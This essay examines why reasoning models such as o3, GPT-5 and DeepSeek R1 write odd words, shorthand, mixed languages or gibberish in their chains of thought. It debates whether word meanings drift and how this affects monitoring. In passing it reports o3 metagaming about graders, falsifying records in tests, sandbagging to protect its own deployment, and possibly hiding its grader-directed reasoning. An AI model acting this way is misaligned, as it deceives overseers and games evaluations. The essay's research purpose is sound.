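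In an August 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen says the words were about as rare in o3's reasoning as on the web at the start of capabilities training, the stage that rewards a model for succeeding at difficult tasks. Their frequency then rose enormously, so o3 didn't simply inherit the habit from human writing.

The odd words were also more frequent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, than on tests of the model's alignment. The rates are per reasoning token, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the difference. The difference counts against the idea that o3 uses odd words to hide its thoughts, because it has little to hide when answering a chemistry question.

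The mixture of words also varied between tests. On some, o3 wrote "illusions" constantly, while on others it used "marinade" more. The counts fit two explanations. The words may suit different kinds of work, or o3 may be more likely to repeat a word once it is in the text, and different tests happen to start it off with different words.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist has published part of o3's reasoning on a GPQA chemistry question. A chemist could follow much of it, since o3 works out where a double bond lies and which side of it a group of atoms is on. Between these steps it writes "But vantage illusions parted", "Ok overshadow" and "Let's marinade". "Let's marinade" might mean letting the problem sink in. "Let's create vantage" is also easy to guess, because o3 then picks a way of picturing the molecule. But "vantage illusions parted" recurs with different chemistry around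 it, and nothing in the surrounding text suggests what it could add.

1a3orn suspected that such passages were perhaps one in a thousand, picked because they were weird. After seeing the figures for "overshadow" and GPQA in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn agreed that the words are "very common", but still had a reservation about which passages people get to read. If "overshadow" were scattered through easy school arithmetic, it would look much more like filler than it does in a story about deceiving an overseer. Schoen replied that the 2025 study almost always printed randomly chosen examples beside the selected ones. That seems a good answer about how common the words are, but it doesn't help much in working out what they do, since a random passage can be just as hard to interpret.

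### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator"

The words whose use changed most clearly were harder to find than "overshadow", and Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that spotting them took extensive manual review.

Their study is about metagaming, their name for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of a task. (In tabletop games, players metagame when they use knowledge that their characters wouldn't have.) In one of their five main tests, a model fills in a survey about the powers it would like in a later deployment. It then has to send a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the powers if the answers seem too power-seeking. A model that metagames thinks about whoever wrote the story and how they will grade the result, while one that stays within the story thinks about the board.

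Early in o3's capabilities training, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare. As training went on, o3 used them more, and a growing proportion of the uses referred to something outside the task's scenario, according to a language model that read each use in context. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that "watcher" might at first refer to something within the task that checks the answer to a particular problem. Later, it more often referred to whoever might judge the model's answers as a whole.

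Part of this apparent semantic drift could instead reflect a change in what o3 wrote about. During the same training, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. If a builder takes up birdwatching, "crane" will refer to a bird more often in his diary, though neither sense of the word has changed. Likewise, "watchers" is an ordinary English word for people who are watching, and o3 may just have written about them more often. This explanation works less well for "aggregator", which is not a normal name for someone who grades an answer.

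To help separate the two explanations, researchers could measure what share of references to a grader use "aggregator" where English would have "grader" or "examiner", as well as what share of uses of "aggregator" refer to a grader. If the share of grader references that use "aggregator" also rose, the model's vocabulary changed and not just its interests.

Even so, these are the clearest cases of drift in o3's reasoning, because a reader can check a guess about a word's meaning against the rest of the sentence. They also show that searching by frequency can miss words that have taken on a steady new use. The comparison with web text picked out "disclaim" and "overshadows", which often occur in reasoning that has broken down, but people found the words with steady new uses only by reading the transcripts.

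### A wrong belief or a different word

o3 often mentions "Redwood". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and the obvious reading is that o3 is talking about it. But across the five tests o3 uses the name more often than "OpenAI". In one of them the rate reaches 0.35 per 1,000 reasoning tokens, or about once every 2,900 tokens. Schoen and Nitishinskaya find that it usually has something to do with deception, evaluation or alignment, and that o3 seems to apply it to almost anything in that area. It sometimes occurs with names such as "PharmaQualityBot", when o3 is recalling similar tasks that may never have existed.

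The evaluation organisation METR noticed that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, sometimes realised it was in an evaluation but attributed it to organisations such as Redwood, which METR treated as a mistake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya answer that it may not be a mistake if the model uses "Redwood" loosely for safety testing in general. As with Davidson's ketch and yawl, the speaker may be wrong about the facts or may be using the word differently.

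Davidson's listener could settle the question by considering what his friend was able to see. This helps less here, because a model can't see who wrote a test, and Redwood is a reasonable guess. What the model infers next is better evidence. If it considers how Redwood in particular designs its tests, "Redwood" is still a name. If it concludes only that someone is testing it, "a safety test" would be a good translation.

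"Myself" is harder to interpret. OpenAI's models write their chain of thought in an analysis channel and their final answer in a separate one. Schoen's best guess is that "Myself" refers to the character that writes the analysis, not "ChatGPT", which answers the user. In a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best jointly by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other, o3 sometimes reasons that training will make ChatGPT cooperate, so "myself" can safely betray it.

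nostalgebraist found this idea attractive at first but came to doubt it, since "Myself" often seems interchangeable with "I" or "we". One transcript that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published supports both of them. In it, o3 writes "Myself (analysis channel) is internal", which fits Schoen's reading exactly, and later "Myself as ChatGPT", which doesn't. Possibly o3 makes the distinction only when it matters, as in the prisoner's dilemma. People do something similar when they say "the old me", without giving "me" a special meaning the rest of the time.

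o3 also writes "autop", apparently for the software that runs or grades a test. A later rerun of the counts found that this word, too, rose from almost nothing during capabilities training. It may come from AutoPrompt, the name of a 2020 technique for writing prompts automatically, but this is a guess based on how o3 uses it.

### The third that makes sense

Schoen has probably read as much of this text as anyone. On The Cognitive Revolution, he estimated that the odd words make good sense about a third of the time and not much sense otherwise. Asked to define "illusions", he said that the uses he could follow were those closest to English, such as having "illusions of passing test". He had never seen the word used for something completely unrelated, like a truck, but it didn't always refer to hiding something. His team gave up its early plan to make a dictionary because the words' meanings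 depended too much on context.

The estimate is informal and could be wrong in either direction. Schoen himself mentions the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to see. Readers recognise uses that resemble English, so a use with a consistent meaning far from the English one will be counted among the two thirds. An experienced reader can also find a sense for almost anything, so some of the meanings found in the other third may come more from the reader than from the model.

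In o3's reasoning, the word "illusions" has a clear meaning in some passages and no apparent meaning in others. In one transcript from before o3's safety training, the model speculates about the purpose of a test and writes, "ChatGPT is designed to disclaim illusions of oversight". The next lines make this clear, as o3 supposes that the designers would want ChatGPT to deny that anyone is evaluating it. Here "disclaim" means "deny", and "illusions" are ideas that the model is supposed to treat as false. In the survey test, by contrast, o3 writes, "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". In another passage, it lists network access as a possible upgrade, adds "makes illusions", and continues with the list. Both passages seem to lose nothing without the phrase, so it looks like a verbal tic.

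Some of the strange wording in o3's reasoning came from its prompt. The survey transcript refers repeatedly to AIDE, which a reader might take for another of o3's private words. Schoen's team had copied the name of a software framework into the prompt to make the scenario more realistic, and o3 confidently invented explanations of what the letters stood for. The same prompt contained the phrase "layer deployment", a typing error. It is worth checking whether a word came from the prompt before treating it as part of a model's own language.

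Schoen compares the reasoning to the notes he keeps on his phone. It doesn't seem especially compressed, because o3 often copies out a whole question that is already in its input. In his view, the model has plenty of space to reason in and nothing keeps its wording in standard English. He suspects that the odd words first became frequent for no particular reason and that some of them later became useful to the model. On Millikan's and Shea's accounts, such a word could still acquire content once training began to preserve it because of what it was used for.

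### Repetitive loops

In its worst passages, o3 repeats the same few words, and these loops have shaped most people's idea of its reasoning. Schoen and his colleagues later got permission to release a few transcripts from before o3's safety training. Odd words such as "Myself" and "Redwood" are common in them, but repetitive strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" are much rarer. This is some evidence against the natural assumption that capabilities training produced both the vocabulary and the loops.

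Schoen was surprised by this. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, he argues that safety training largely caused the loops. During that training, OpenAI taught o3 to imitate examples of reasoning, which directly affects the wording of the chain of thought. It isn't clear why this would cause loops, and outsiders have seen only a handful of the earlier transcripts. But if Schoen is right, the vocabulary and the loops have different causes. People often argue that o3's reasoning isn't a language because no efficient language would repeat a word a hundred times. This is a good argument about the loops, but it doesn't apply to a single "watchers" in the middle of a sentence.

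nostalgebraist and Schoen disagree about a good deal, including whether drift is the default result of this kind of training, but they agree about this much. Both think that the repeated sequences probably do nothing. Neither thinks that every use of an odd word is like that. nostalgebraist accepts that simply deleting these words everywhere would probably harm the model, and Schoen says it would obviously be a bad idea to delete "Myself" or "Redwood" where o3 is using them to reason.

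Schoen and nostalgebraist interpret the cases in between differently. Schoen sees a spectrum from fifty repetitions of "marinade illusions" to "watchers might check", with many uses that are hard to place. nostalgebraist is struck by how easily o3 slips from an opaque but plausible use into a loop and back, and takes this as a sign that the entire vocabulary is an accident of badly constrained training. Both views allow that some of the words are useful, even if they arose by accident and a better-trained model would not need them.

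Experiments should therefore test loops and isolated uses separately. If most of the odd words in a transcript are in loops, deleting every odd word could have little effect on the average result, even if the few isolated ones were essential.

### Asking o3 what it meant

To find out what the words mean, nostalgebraist tried several ways of asking the model that uses them. One of the simplest was to give o3 the words "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" and ask it to keep thinking until it understood them.

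o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle that somebody had set. It counted the letters in each word and turned the counts into letters of the alphabet, which gave "HFIJGHFH" (it had miscounted "purposely"). It replaced the words with synonyms, "soak split mirages eclipse advantage intentionally me deny", and tried to make an anagram from their initials. "Misnamed" almost worked, but there was no *n*. Then it considered that the phrase might be nonsense and that the trick was to "disclaim illusions", and at this point it fell into a loop. It wrote the same 14-word sequence 14 times, added "(lol)", told itself to stop and think more simply, and went back to trying ciphers. More loops followed. At no point did o3 remark that it was producing the very thing it was trying to explain.

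nostalgebraist takes this as a sign that the words have no meaning for o3, though without being fully convinced by it. Schoen considers the inference invalid. OpenAI's models treat the user's text and their own analysis as separate channels, and a model may be able to use a word in one channel without recognising it in another. He has seen something similar with the final answer. Asked there about a word it uses constantly in its analysis, the model responds as if it had never come across it. nostalgebraist replies that in this test the loops and the failed attempts to interpret the phrase were side by side in the same channel.

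That reply weakens the point about channels, but a simpler objection to the test is that being able to use a word is different from being able to explain it. Most English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and never "an old little lovely house", but few could state the rule they are following. The phrase was also a poor choice because it strings together eight odd words with no context. A person asked to interpret "however of the thus although" would do no better, even though all five words are useful. It would be fairer to ask o3 about a passage in which one of the words seems to have a function, such as "They can inspect vantage of conversation". Even a good answer would prove little, because o3 could be guessing from the context, as a human reader would.

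The test is better evidence about the loops. Having the words in its input was enough to make o3 start repeating them in the middle of a task, even though they contributed nothing to it. We would expect this if a loop is a pattern sustained by recent text, and it supports the view that the repetitions are not steps in a calculation.

### Models after o3

Words such as "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" also turn up in the reasoning that METR published from GPT-5. In one excerpt about writing code, the model writes "Now overshadow", then "Now sedation", and soon afterwards the perfectly clear "Let's craft code step by step". ("Let's craft" is a favourite phrase of several generations of OpenAI models, usually when they are about to compose an answer.)

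GPT-5 uses the same words, but it may not be an independent case. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's reasoning, and another participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* suggests that the models may share a base model. In either case, GPT-5 could have inherited "marinade" even if the word wasn't useful. It would be much more interesting if an independently trained model arrived at the same word, because Lewis's account of convention leads us to expect a different one.

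GPT-5 also has a habit that o3 lacked. It replaces an important word with only a space and quotation marks, so that a sentence amounts to "we need to remember blank". If these gaps stand for anything, a dictionary couldn't show what, because the gap looks the same each time. For the same reason, later passes of the model can't recover the missing word from the token alone. They might recover it from the activations computed at that position, but a person who reads only the text has no access to those.

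The trend since then is unclear. METR found limited evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, used less non-standard language than GPT-5, though excerpts from the newer model still contained some of the same unusual words. Two GPT-5.2 transcripts in another paper contained none of them, but two transcripts are very little evidence.

A later programming model used non-Latin scripts more often in its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The measure probably misses some foreign words, since it wouldn't count French or Spanish ones. It also counts tokens rather than words, and a language model may need several tokens for a single word in an unfamiliar script.

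Apollo reports that these foreign words often have the right meaning for the English words they replace. This makes them much easier to read than "overshadow", because anyone with a dictionary can check them. But they are also more common when the reasoning has deteriorated into repetitive loops. Similarly, some uses of o3's unusual English words have a clear meaning, but the words become more common as the reasoning breaks down.

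Newer examples come from researchers who extracted hidden reasoning from several companies' models with a trick the companies have since blocked. Schoen points to a model in this material that uses "mania" when things are going well and "gloom" when they aren't. It writes that it has no solution, adds "Gloom", and moves on. A reader can learn these words as quickly as "brindle" and "sallow" in the invented example, because the surrounding text is readable.

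### What outsiders cannot check

Word counts and close reading have established that o3's odd words are common, that they spread during capabilities training, and that they also appear when the model has nothing to hide. Some have a use that a careful reader can follow. This evidence doesn't show that the model's later passes use the choice of word, and a swap test would be needed to show that.

A falling count can also mislead. In one test Schoen and Nitishinskaya used, o3 has to decide whether to falsify records at a water treatment plant. Between the end of capabilities training and the released model, the share of transcripts with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders while still acting on them. The researchers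 say they can't yet tell which. If "watchers" disappeared from the text, that would fit both explanations equally well.

Understanding the words in a model's reasoning does not always reveal why it acted. In some tests of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, Schoen found that the model gave five or more reasons for doing so in 50 or 60% of cases, many of them in understandable English. His team learned more by changing the scenario. The model sandbagged only when a good score would threaten its own deployment or abilities, not when the score had other consequences.

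People outside the companies can do little of this work. OpenAI normally shows users only a summary of the reasoning, so they can't draw a random sample, count words or compare checkpoints. Researchers who get access can't always publish what they see. METR wrote its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Sato, who worked on METR's earlier GPT-5 report, says the public version leaves out some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that this didn't affect the conclusions.

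These restrictions matter more for this subject than for most. A short extract may be enough to show that a model planned to cheat, but people need to see an odd word in many different contexts to learn it, and longer extracts would provide those contexts. Outsiders can study o3's use of "vantage" in perhaps a few dozen sentences, most of them chosen by someone else. They need a model with public weights to see every token it writes, and to change the words and run it again.

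## Shorthand, mixed languages and gibberish in open models

DeepSeek and several other companies publish the weights of their reasoning models, so outsiders can run these models and read every token of their reasoning. nostalgebraist has read a lot of it and found nothing as strange as o3's reasoning. But open models do abbreviate, switch languages mid-sentence and occasionally write complete nonsense, and any of these can look like the beginning of a private language.

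### Abbreviations that save no tokens

1a3orn's 2026 essay *The unintelligibility is ours* is mostly about the reasoning of one open model, DeepSeek V3.2. 1a3orn gave it logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Such puzzles are easy to generate in any number, so these were almost certainly new to the model. 1a3orn acknowledges that they call for only a narrow kind of reasoning.

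V3.2 starts a puzzle in more or less complete sentences. As the chain of thought grows, its sentences become clipped and informal, and it drops verbs, then spaces. 1a3orn measured this with two crude counts. Later in the chain, forms of the verb "to be" are rarer, and more punctuation marks lack a space after them, as in "1,2,3,4" instead of "1, 2, 3, 4".

DeepSeek penalised long chains of thought when it trained V3.2, so the model may have learned a shorthand that avoids the penalty by packing more into each token. This would be worrying, because the shorthand would get denser with further training until nobody could follow it. If this explanation is right, the shorthand should at least save tokens.

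The shorthand mostly doesn't save tokens. In one chain, the model shortens Dog to "Dg", Fish to "Fs", Cat to "Ct" and Bird to "Bd". The penalty applies to tokens, not letters, and a model's vocabulary usually has a single token for a common word, while an unusual string may take several. "Dg" and "Fs" take two tokens each, and "Ct" and "Bd" take one each, for a total of six. The four full names take one token each, for a total of four. 1a3orn also spelled out the abbreviations in a later 92-token passage, changing nothing else, and the new version had 89 tokens.

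Writing "Dg" saves a person pen strokes, but that benefit doesn't apply to a model. The likely explanation is that V3.2 was trained on many hurried human notes and continues in that style once its own text resembles them. Biddulph, commenting on the essay, sees a resemblance to vestigial reasoning. The model may have learned this shorthand from people, whether or not it is efficient for a model.

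This test covers only the abbreviations. Leaving out "is" saves a token, so the length penalty may well have encouraged the dropped verbs. But people also leave out "is" in their notes, so only the abbreviations distinguish between the two explanations.

The Chinese in V3.2's reasoning gives a second clue. DeepSeek rewarded this model for keeping to one language, but a Chinese word still appears now and then in an English chain. It usually makes sense in context, as when the model writes 至少, "at least". Occasionally a character makes no sense but sounds exactly like one that would. In an example that another forum user had noticed, the model writes 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, which means roughly "don't know either". The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling the sound in Latin letters and choosing from the characters that match, so they can easily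 pick the wrong one. The model presumably learned the mistake from text that people typed. A model building a new code out of Chinese characters would have no particular reason to confuse two that sound alike.

1a3orn has read hundreds of reasoning chains from various open models and concludes that they invariably imitate human shorthand. If so, people can recover the text's meaning, because people invented the conventions. One participant in the discussion objects that notes can be English in principle and still be very hard for anyone but their author to follow, as many people's notebooks are.

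1a3orn also thinks natural drift is unlikely, but concedes that the essay contains no argument against it. Counting tokens couldn't provide one, because a word takes the same number of tokens after its meaning changes.

### Two languages in one chain

Mixing languages was a much bigger problem in R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek rewarded only for correct answers and the right tags. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's report, links the mixing to the base model, which had learned mainly from English and Chinese. A reader who knows both languages can follow a mixed sentence, since the Chinese words still have their Chinese meanings. The mixture may even be better than either language alone, because the model can use whichever suits the step. People who believe this usually cite the performance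 that DeepSeek lost when it discouraged mixing.

DeepSeek discouraged it with a reward that is a simple fraction:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If a 500-word chain for an English question contains 25 Chinese words, it scores 475/500 = 0.95, which DeepSeek adds directly to the reward for the answer. Losing 0.05 can matter even though a correct answer earns a whole point, because the training program scores each attempt against the others in its group. If all 16 attempts at an easy question are correct, and half are entirely in English while the rest are 5% Chinese, their rewards are 2 and 1.95. The mean is 1.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the English attempts get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones −1. On a harder question that only four of the 16 get right, the same 5% changes the advantage by only about 0.1. The pressure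 to use one language is therefore strongest on questions the model can already answer.

The loss of performance was measured in an experiment on a much smaller model, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes in an appendix. The company trained a model with 7 billion parameters, which had learned from the same starting examples as R1, both with and without the language reward. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on, while with it the language stayed consistent. The two versions did about equally well on a mathematics benchmark, and the one with the reward did slightly worse on a coding benchmark.

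This is weak evidence that the mixture expressed something English couldn't. Almost any extra demand can lower performance slightly, because it adds a second training goal that sometimes conflicts with the first. If DeepSeek had rewarded chains for avoiding commas, accuracy might also have dropped slightly, but that wouldn't show that commas express thoughts words can't. One participant in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay argues similarly that even if a model copied a human mathematician's shorthand word for word, a reward for standard language would penalise it, and performance might fall.

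The model could also be better at some steps in Chinese without the Chinese meaning anything more. Someone who learned arithmetic in Lisbon may still do sums in Portuguese after thirty years in London. *Sete* means the same as "seven", but the person has had more practice with it. Guo and colleagues suggest a similar reason why R1 sometimes reasons in English about questions asked in languages other than English and Chinese. The base model worked mainly in those two languages, so it may get better results reasoning in them.

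Mixing languages does not always help. Xie and colleagues found in 2025 that responses to logic problems were more accurate when they kept to one language. This could be because mixing reduces accuracy or because models mix more on problems that are hard for them, but the result fits poorly with the view that mixing is a better way to think.

DeepSeek also used translation. Before it introduced the language reward, it collected R1-Zero's chains for thousands of questions, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them in the language of the question. People checked the results. Guo and colleagues report scores for each stage of the training that followed:

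| Test | R1-Zero | After learning from the readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics contest | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

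In the second and third rows, the readable model never caught up with R1-Zero, which could be evidence that R1-Zero's raw reasoning had something extra. DeepSeek allows that the raw chains "may possess potential" beyond what people would think of. But it attributes the first drop to the small number of readable examples, and the scores rose again during the stage that introduced the language reward. R1 also had to learn to follow instructions, write poems and avoid harmful answers, any of which could have weakened its mathematics.

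These stages change too many things at once to answer the question. A better test would be to stop R1-Zero halfway through a mixed-language chain and let it continue, once from the original text and once from a faithful translation.

### A garbled result and its cause

In 2025, Jozdien's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* seemed to show that R1 often wrote real gibberish. Jozdien took the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder, and sampled three responses to each from R1. GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read. R1 averaged 4.31, where higher scores mean less legible text, and some of the chains were complete nonsense.

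nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot, found this surprising, because its reasoning was normally fluent even on long, hard problems. The garbled examples looked like the output of a badly configured server, which nostalgebraist calls "token soup". One of them includes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" and goes on to give a final answer of 2. Token soup looks almost as if someone had drawn each token at random from the entire vocabulary, whereas o3 overuses a small set of favourite words. It can also turn up in the final answer, which is hard to square with the idea of a special language for reasoning.

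Jozdien had reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosting companies. The requests had gone to a host called Targon. In April 2026, nostalgebraist published *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, which repeats the experiment with the same code and a different host, Novita:

| Host | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original) | 4.31 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
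| Novita (re-run) | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No chain from Novita scored above 5. Only three scored exactly 5, and for two of those the grader complained about chemical notation or chemical names. (Language models have faults as judges of legibility, but they could hardly account for a gap like this one.)

Novita could still have been the host running the altered copy. Jozdien had noticed earlier that some hosts returned readable reasoning, but those hosts said they used quantised versions of R1, which store the network's numbers less precisely to save memory. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Novita and Targon both used the same 8-bit format. DeepSeek itself no longer offered R1, so there was no official version to compare them with. Accuracy was the next best guide, because damaging a model rarely improves its answers to graduate-level science questions.

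In the original data, 42 of the 60 most garbled responses were wrong. By my arithmetic from the published percentages, about a third of the other responses were wrong. Hard questions could explain some of this difference if they cause both gibberish and mistakes, so nostalgebraist also compared the hosts on the same questions. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was most garbled, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

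Jozdien found the re-run "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results, leaving some of the paper's claims without good evidence. Jozdien also said that testing each host's accuracy first would have been better than relying on OpenRouter's labels.

They still disagreed a little about the accuracy figures. Jozdien pointed out that garbled reasoning might help a model while being worse than the readable reasoning it could have written. In the original paper, Jozdien had sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, though on many individual questions the more legible responses were either more or less accurate than the others. nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run compares gibberish with readable reasoning, not with having no reasoning in its place. Testing whether the gibberish helped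 at all would require cutting the reasoning off where the gibberish starts. nostalgebraist suspects that it didn't help, but calls this a hunch.

The first step with unreadable text from an open model, then, is to run the model on a different server. If the text disappears and the answers improve, there is nothing to translate. One commenter maintained that even token soup has a structure that people could learn if they tried, but text that a model produces only when its server is misconfigured is unlikely to be a language.

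Hosting may not explain all of R1's nonsense. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) found that R1 sometimes becomes incoherent when its input or its own reasoning grows very long. As with o3's loops, this looks more like a breakdown than a new way of thinking.

### Agents that drifted before reasoning models

Researchers had seen models drift away from human language long before anyone trained them to write chains of thought. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained pairs of agents at Facebook to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then learned from the points they won. When both agents learned from their points, their language diverged from human language, so the researchers kept one agent fixed and gave the other one update on human dialogues after every four updates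 on its points.

The rewarded agent beat one that had only imitated people by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average. But it reached a deal with human partners only 67.3% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the imitator. The rewarded agent's language had also become slightly less typical of people's, despite the precautions. Lewis and colleagues warn that the language was not necessarily worse, because the agent might have been making different offers. Similarly, a change in what o3 wrote about could look like a change in what the word "watchers" meant.

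Other agents start without a human language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur and colleagues had two agents invent a code for a question-and-answer game about simple objects. The agents usually earned nearly perfect rewards, but people couldn't interpret their codes. The codes became more like human language only when the researchers restricted how the agents could communicate.

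The closest parallel to a chain of thought is probably a translation game in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019). One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates the English into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the English is free to change, much like reasoning text when a developer grades only the answer. The English became repetitive. Adding a reward for text to which a language model assigned high probability reduced the drift somewhat but didn't preserve the meaning. The English kept its meaning best when the researchers also required it to match a picture of the scene.

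That result is a warning about rewards such as DeepSeek's, under which "vantage illusions parted" would earn full marks.

A year later, *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reported better results from starting with a model trained on human data, then alternating between imitation and training on the task. DeepSeek also alternated between training on examples and training with rewards to make R1.

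These experiments show that training on outcomes can make a language drift from its human form. But the networks were small and had learned far less human language than R1 or o3 had, so the results are a poor guide to whether or how quickly a large model would drift.

### Does meaning drift unless something prevents it?

Schoen thinks large models drift too. He claims that if developers reward only outcomes and do nothing else about the reasoning, the model's words will move away from their ordinary meanings. He doesn't claim that models invent a new language or naturally fall into loops. He cites the changes in o3's vocabulary during capabilities training, R1-Zero's poor readability and Meta's trouble with gibberish. As weaker support, he mentions that people's private notes and the languages of isolated communities drift in the same way. Length penalties would also compress the reasoning,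 but he expects drift to be the harder problem for readers.

If he is right, tidy English in a new model's reasoning is a reason to suspect that its developer trained the reasoning directly. Schoen worries that researchers will instead assume the developer has become better at training. This matters because a model that has learned to make its reasoning look good may also have learned to leave things out of it.

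nostalgebraist replies that o3 is the exception. The reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families is much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. If drift were the default, some other company should have run into it just by using a simple recipe and not caring much about legibility. R1-Zero was roughly such a case, and nostalgebraist remembers even its reasoning as much more legible than o3's. On this view, the reward for right answers doesn't determine the style of the reasoning very strongly. The result depends on how the model wrote at the start and on messy details of the training.

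1a3orn puts more weight on midtraining, the stage before reinforcement learning in which developers may train a model on examples of reasoning. 1a3orn thinks midtraining largely sets the style, so o3 and its successors count as one piece of evidence, not several. The only independent evidence 1a3orn could find was Jozdien's paper, which the re-run has since made much weaker evidence. On "watchers", 1a3orn remarks that bored nine-year-olds can invent more of a language in five minutes. Schoen answers that nobody was claiming there was a new language, and that the changes in o3's words went well beyond slightly more formal meanings.

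nostalgebraist also complains that Schoen's view seems to fit any observation. If a model's reasoning is illegible, that supports default drift, and if it is legible, the company may have taken hidden countermeasures. R1 had served in both roles. Schoen's answer is that R1-Zero shows what happened without countermeasures and R1 what happened with them. DeepSeek did take a lot of trouble over R1. It even removed chains with mixed languages or long paragraphs from the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples it used in a later stage.

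The complaint seems fair for closed models, since outsiders can't check how they were trained. But default drift does make a prediction about open models whose developers describe the training, and the evidence on those is mixed. DeepSeek's small model began with readable examples, and its language still became less consistent when nothing rewarded consistency. This counts against the idea that a readable start is enough. But switching to Chinese doesn't change what any word means, so the experiment isn't a direct test of semantic drift. V3.2 doesn't support either side, because DeepSeek rewarded it for consistent language.

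Meta's experience with gibberish is similar. Code World Model had also learned from readable examples of reasoning before its reinforcement learning began, and gibberish could still increase later, especially in long software engineering tasks. To stop this, Meta rejected any attempt containing a token that was both rare and extremely improbable, as *CWM* explains. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, numbered roughly from common to rare, and the filter applied only to those numbered above 100,000. The model also had to have given the token a log-probability below

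−log(128,256) − 2

If the model chose tokens at random, each would have a probability of 1 in 128,256. Subtracting 2 from the logarithm of that probability divides it by *e*², or about 7.4, so the threshold is around 1 in 950,000. The filter stopped the increase.

The gibberish that Meta caught therefore contained tokens that the model had treated as almost impossible, rather like token soup. By contrast, o3 must have been giving "watchers" a fairly high probability in the right places by the time it used the word habitually, so a filter like Meta's would have let it through. Meta's result is good evidence that training can reinforce accidents, but it doesn't show that words change their meanings. Reinforcing accidents might eventually change what words mean, because each reinforced accident becomes more probable the next time, but Meta's filter prevented anyone from finding out whether this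 happens.

nostalgebraist accepts that the result shows reinforcement learning can strengthen gibberish, but doubts that it explains why some finished models are more legible than others. Claude is the main example in that argument, because Anthropic's models reason in very readable English. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded or penalised the reasoning of its earlier models but stopped with Claude 4.5. The newer models still began by imitating reasoning from the older ones. Anthropic also accidentally showed the reasoning of several recent models to the program that graded them in some share of training episodes.

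Schoen takes this as evidence that Claude's reasoning is readable because training pushed it that way. nostalgebraist thinks the newer models may simply have had a good starting point, and sees no reason to assume that an accidental leak made their reasoning clearer. OpenAI deliberately trained o3's reasoning on examples during safety training, and the reasoning apparently became more repetitive. Schoen objects that training a model to imitate examples puts different pressure on it than training it to score well with a grader, and that the effect of the first doesn't predict the effect of the second.

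The two explanations of Claude's readable reasoning overlap. If the newer models began with reasoning that Anthropic had previously trained to be readable, they started out readable because of that earlier pressure. Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning that starts out readable stays that way. To test this, a developer could begin with a model that reasons in plain English, reward only its answers for as long as o3's capabilities training lasted, hide the reasoning from every grader, and track how the model uses particular words. DeepSeek and Meta came closest to running this test, but DeepSeek measured only which language the words belonged to, and Meta measured only how rare and improbable the tokens were.

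## Experiments that remove, corrupt or replace the reasoning

A researcher who controls a model can stop it partway through its reasoning, change the text, and let it continue. The researcher can then test what the text does without understanding it. If the model uses the meaning of this text, destroying that meaning should make its answers worse, while rewording the text should do little harm.

The result depends on what else the change destroys. Take the model that works out 17 × 23 × 31 by writing 391, reading it back and multiplying it by 31. A researcher could tamper with the 391 in several ways:

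- Deleting it removes the number and also the forward pass that came with the token.
- Putting a dot in its place removes the number but keeps the forward pass.
- Changing it to 392 keeps a number in the right place but makes it wrong. A model that relies on its notes should then answer 12,152.
- Writing "three hundred and ninety-one" keeps the number and changes only the wording.
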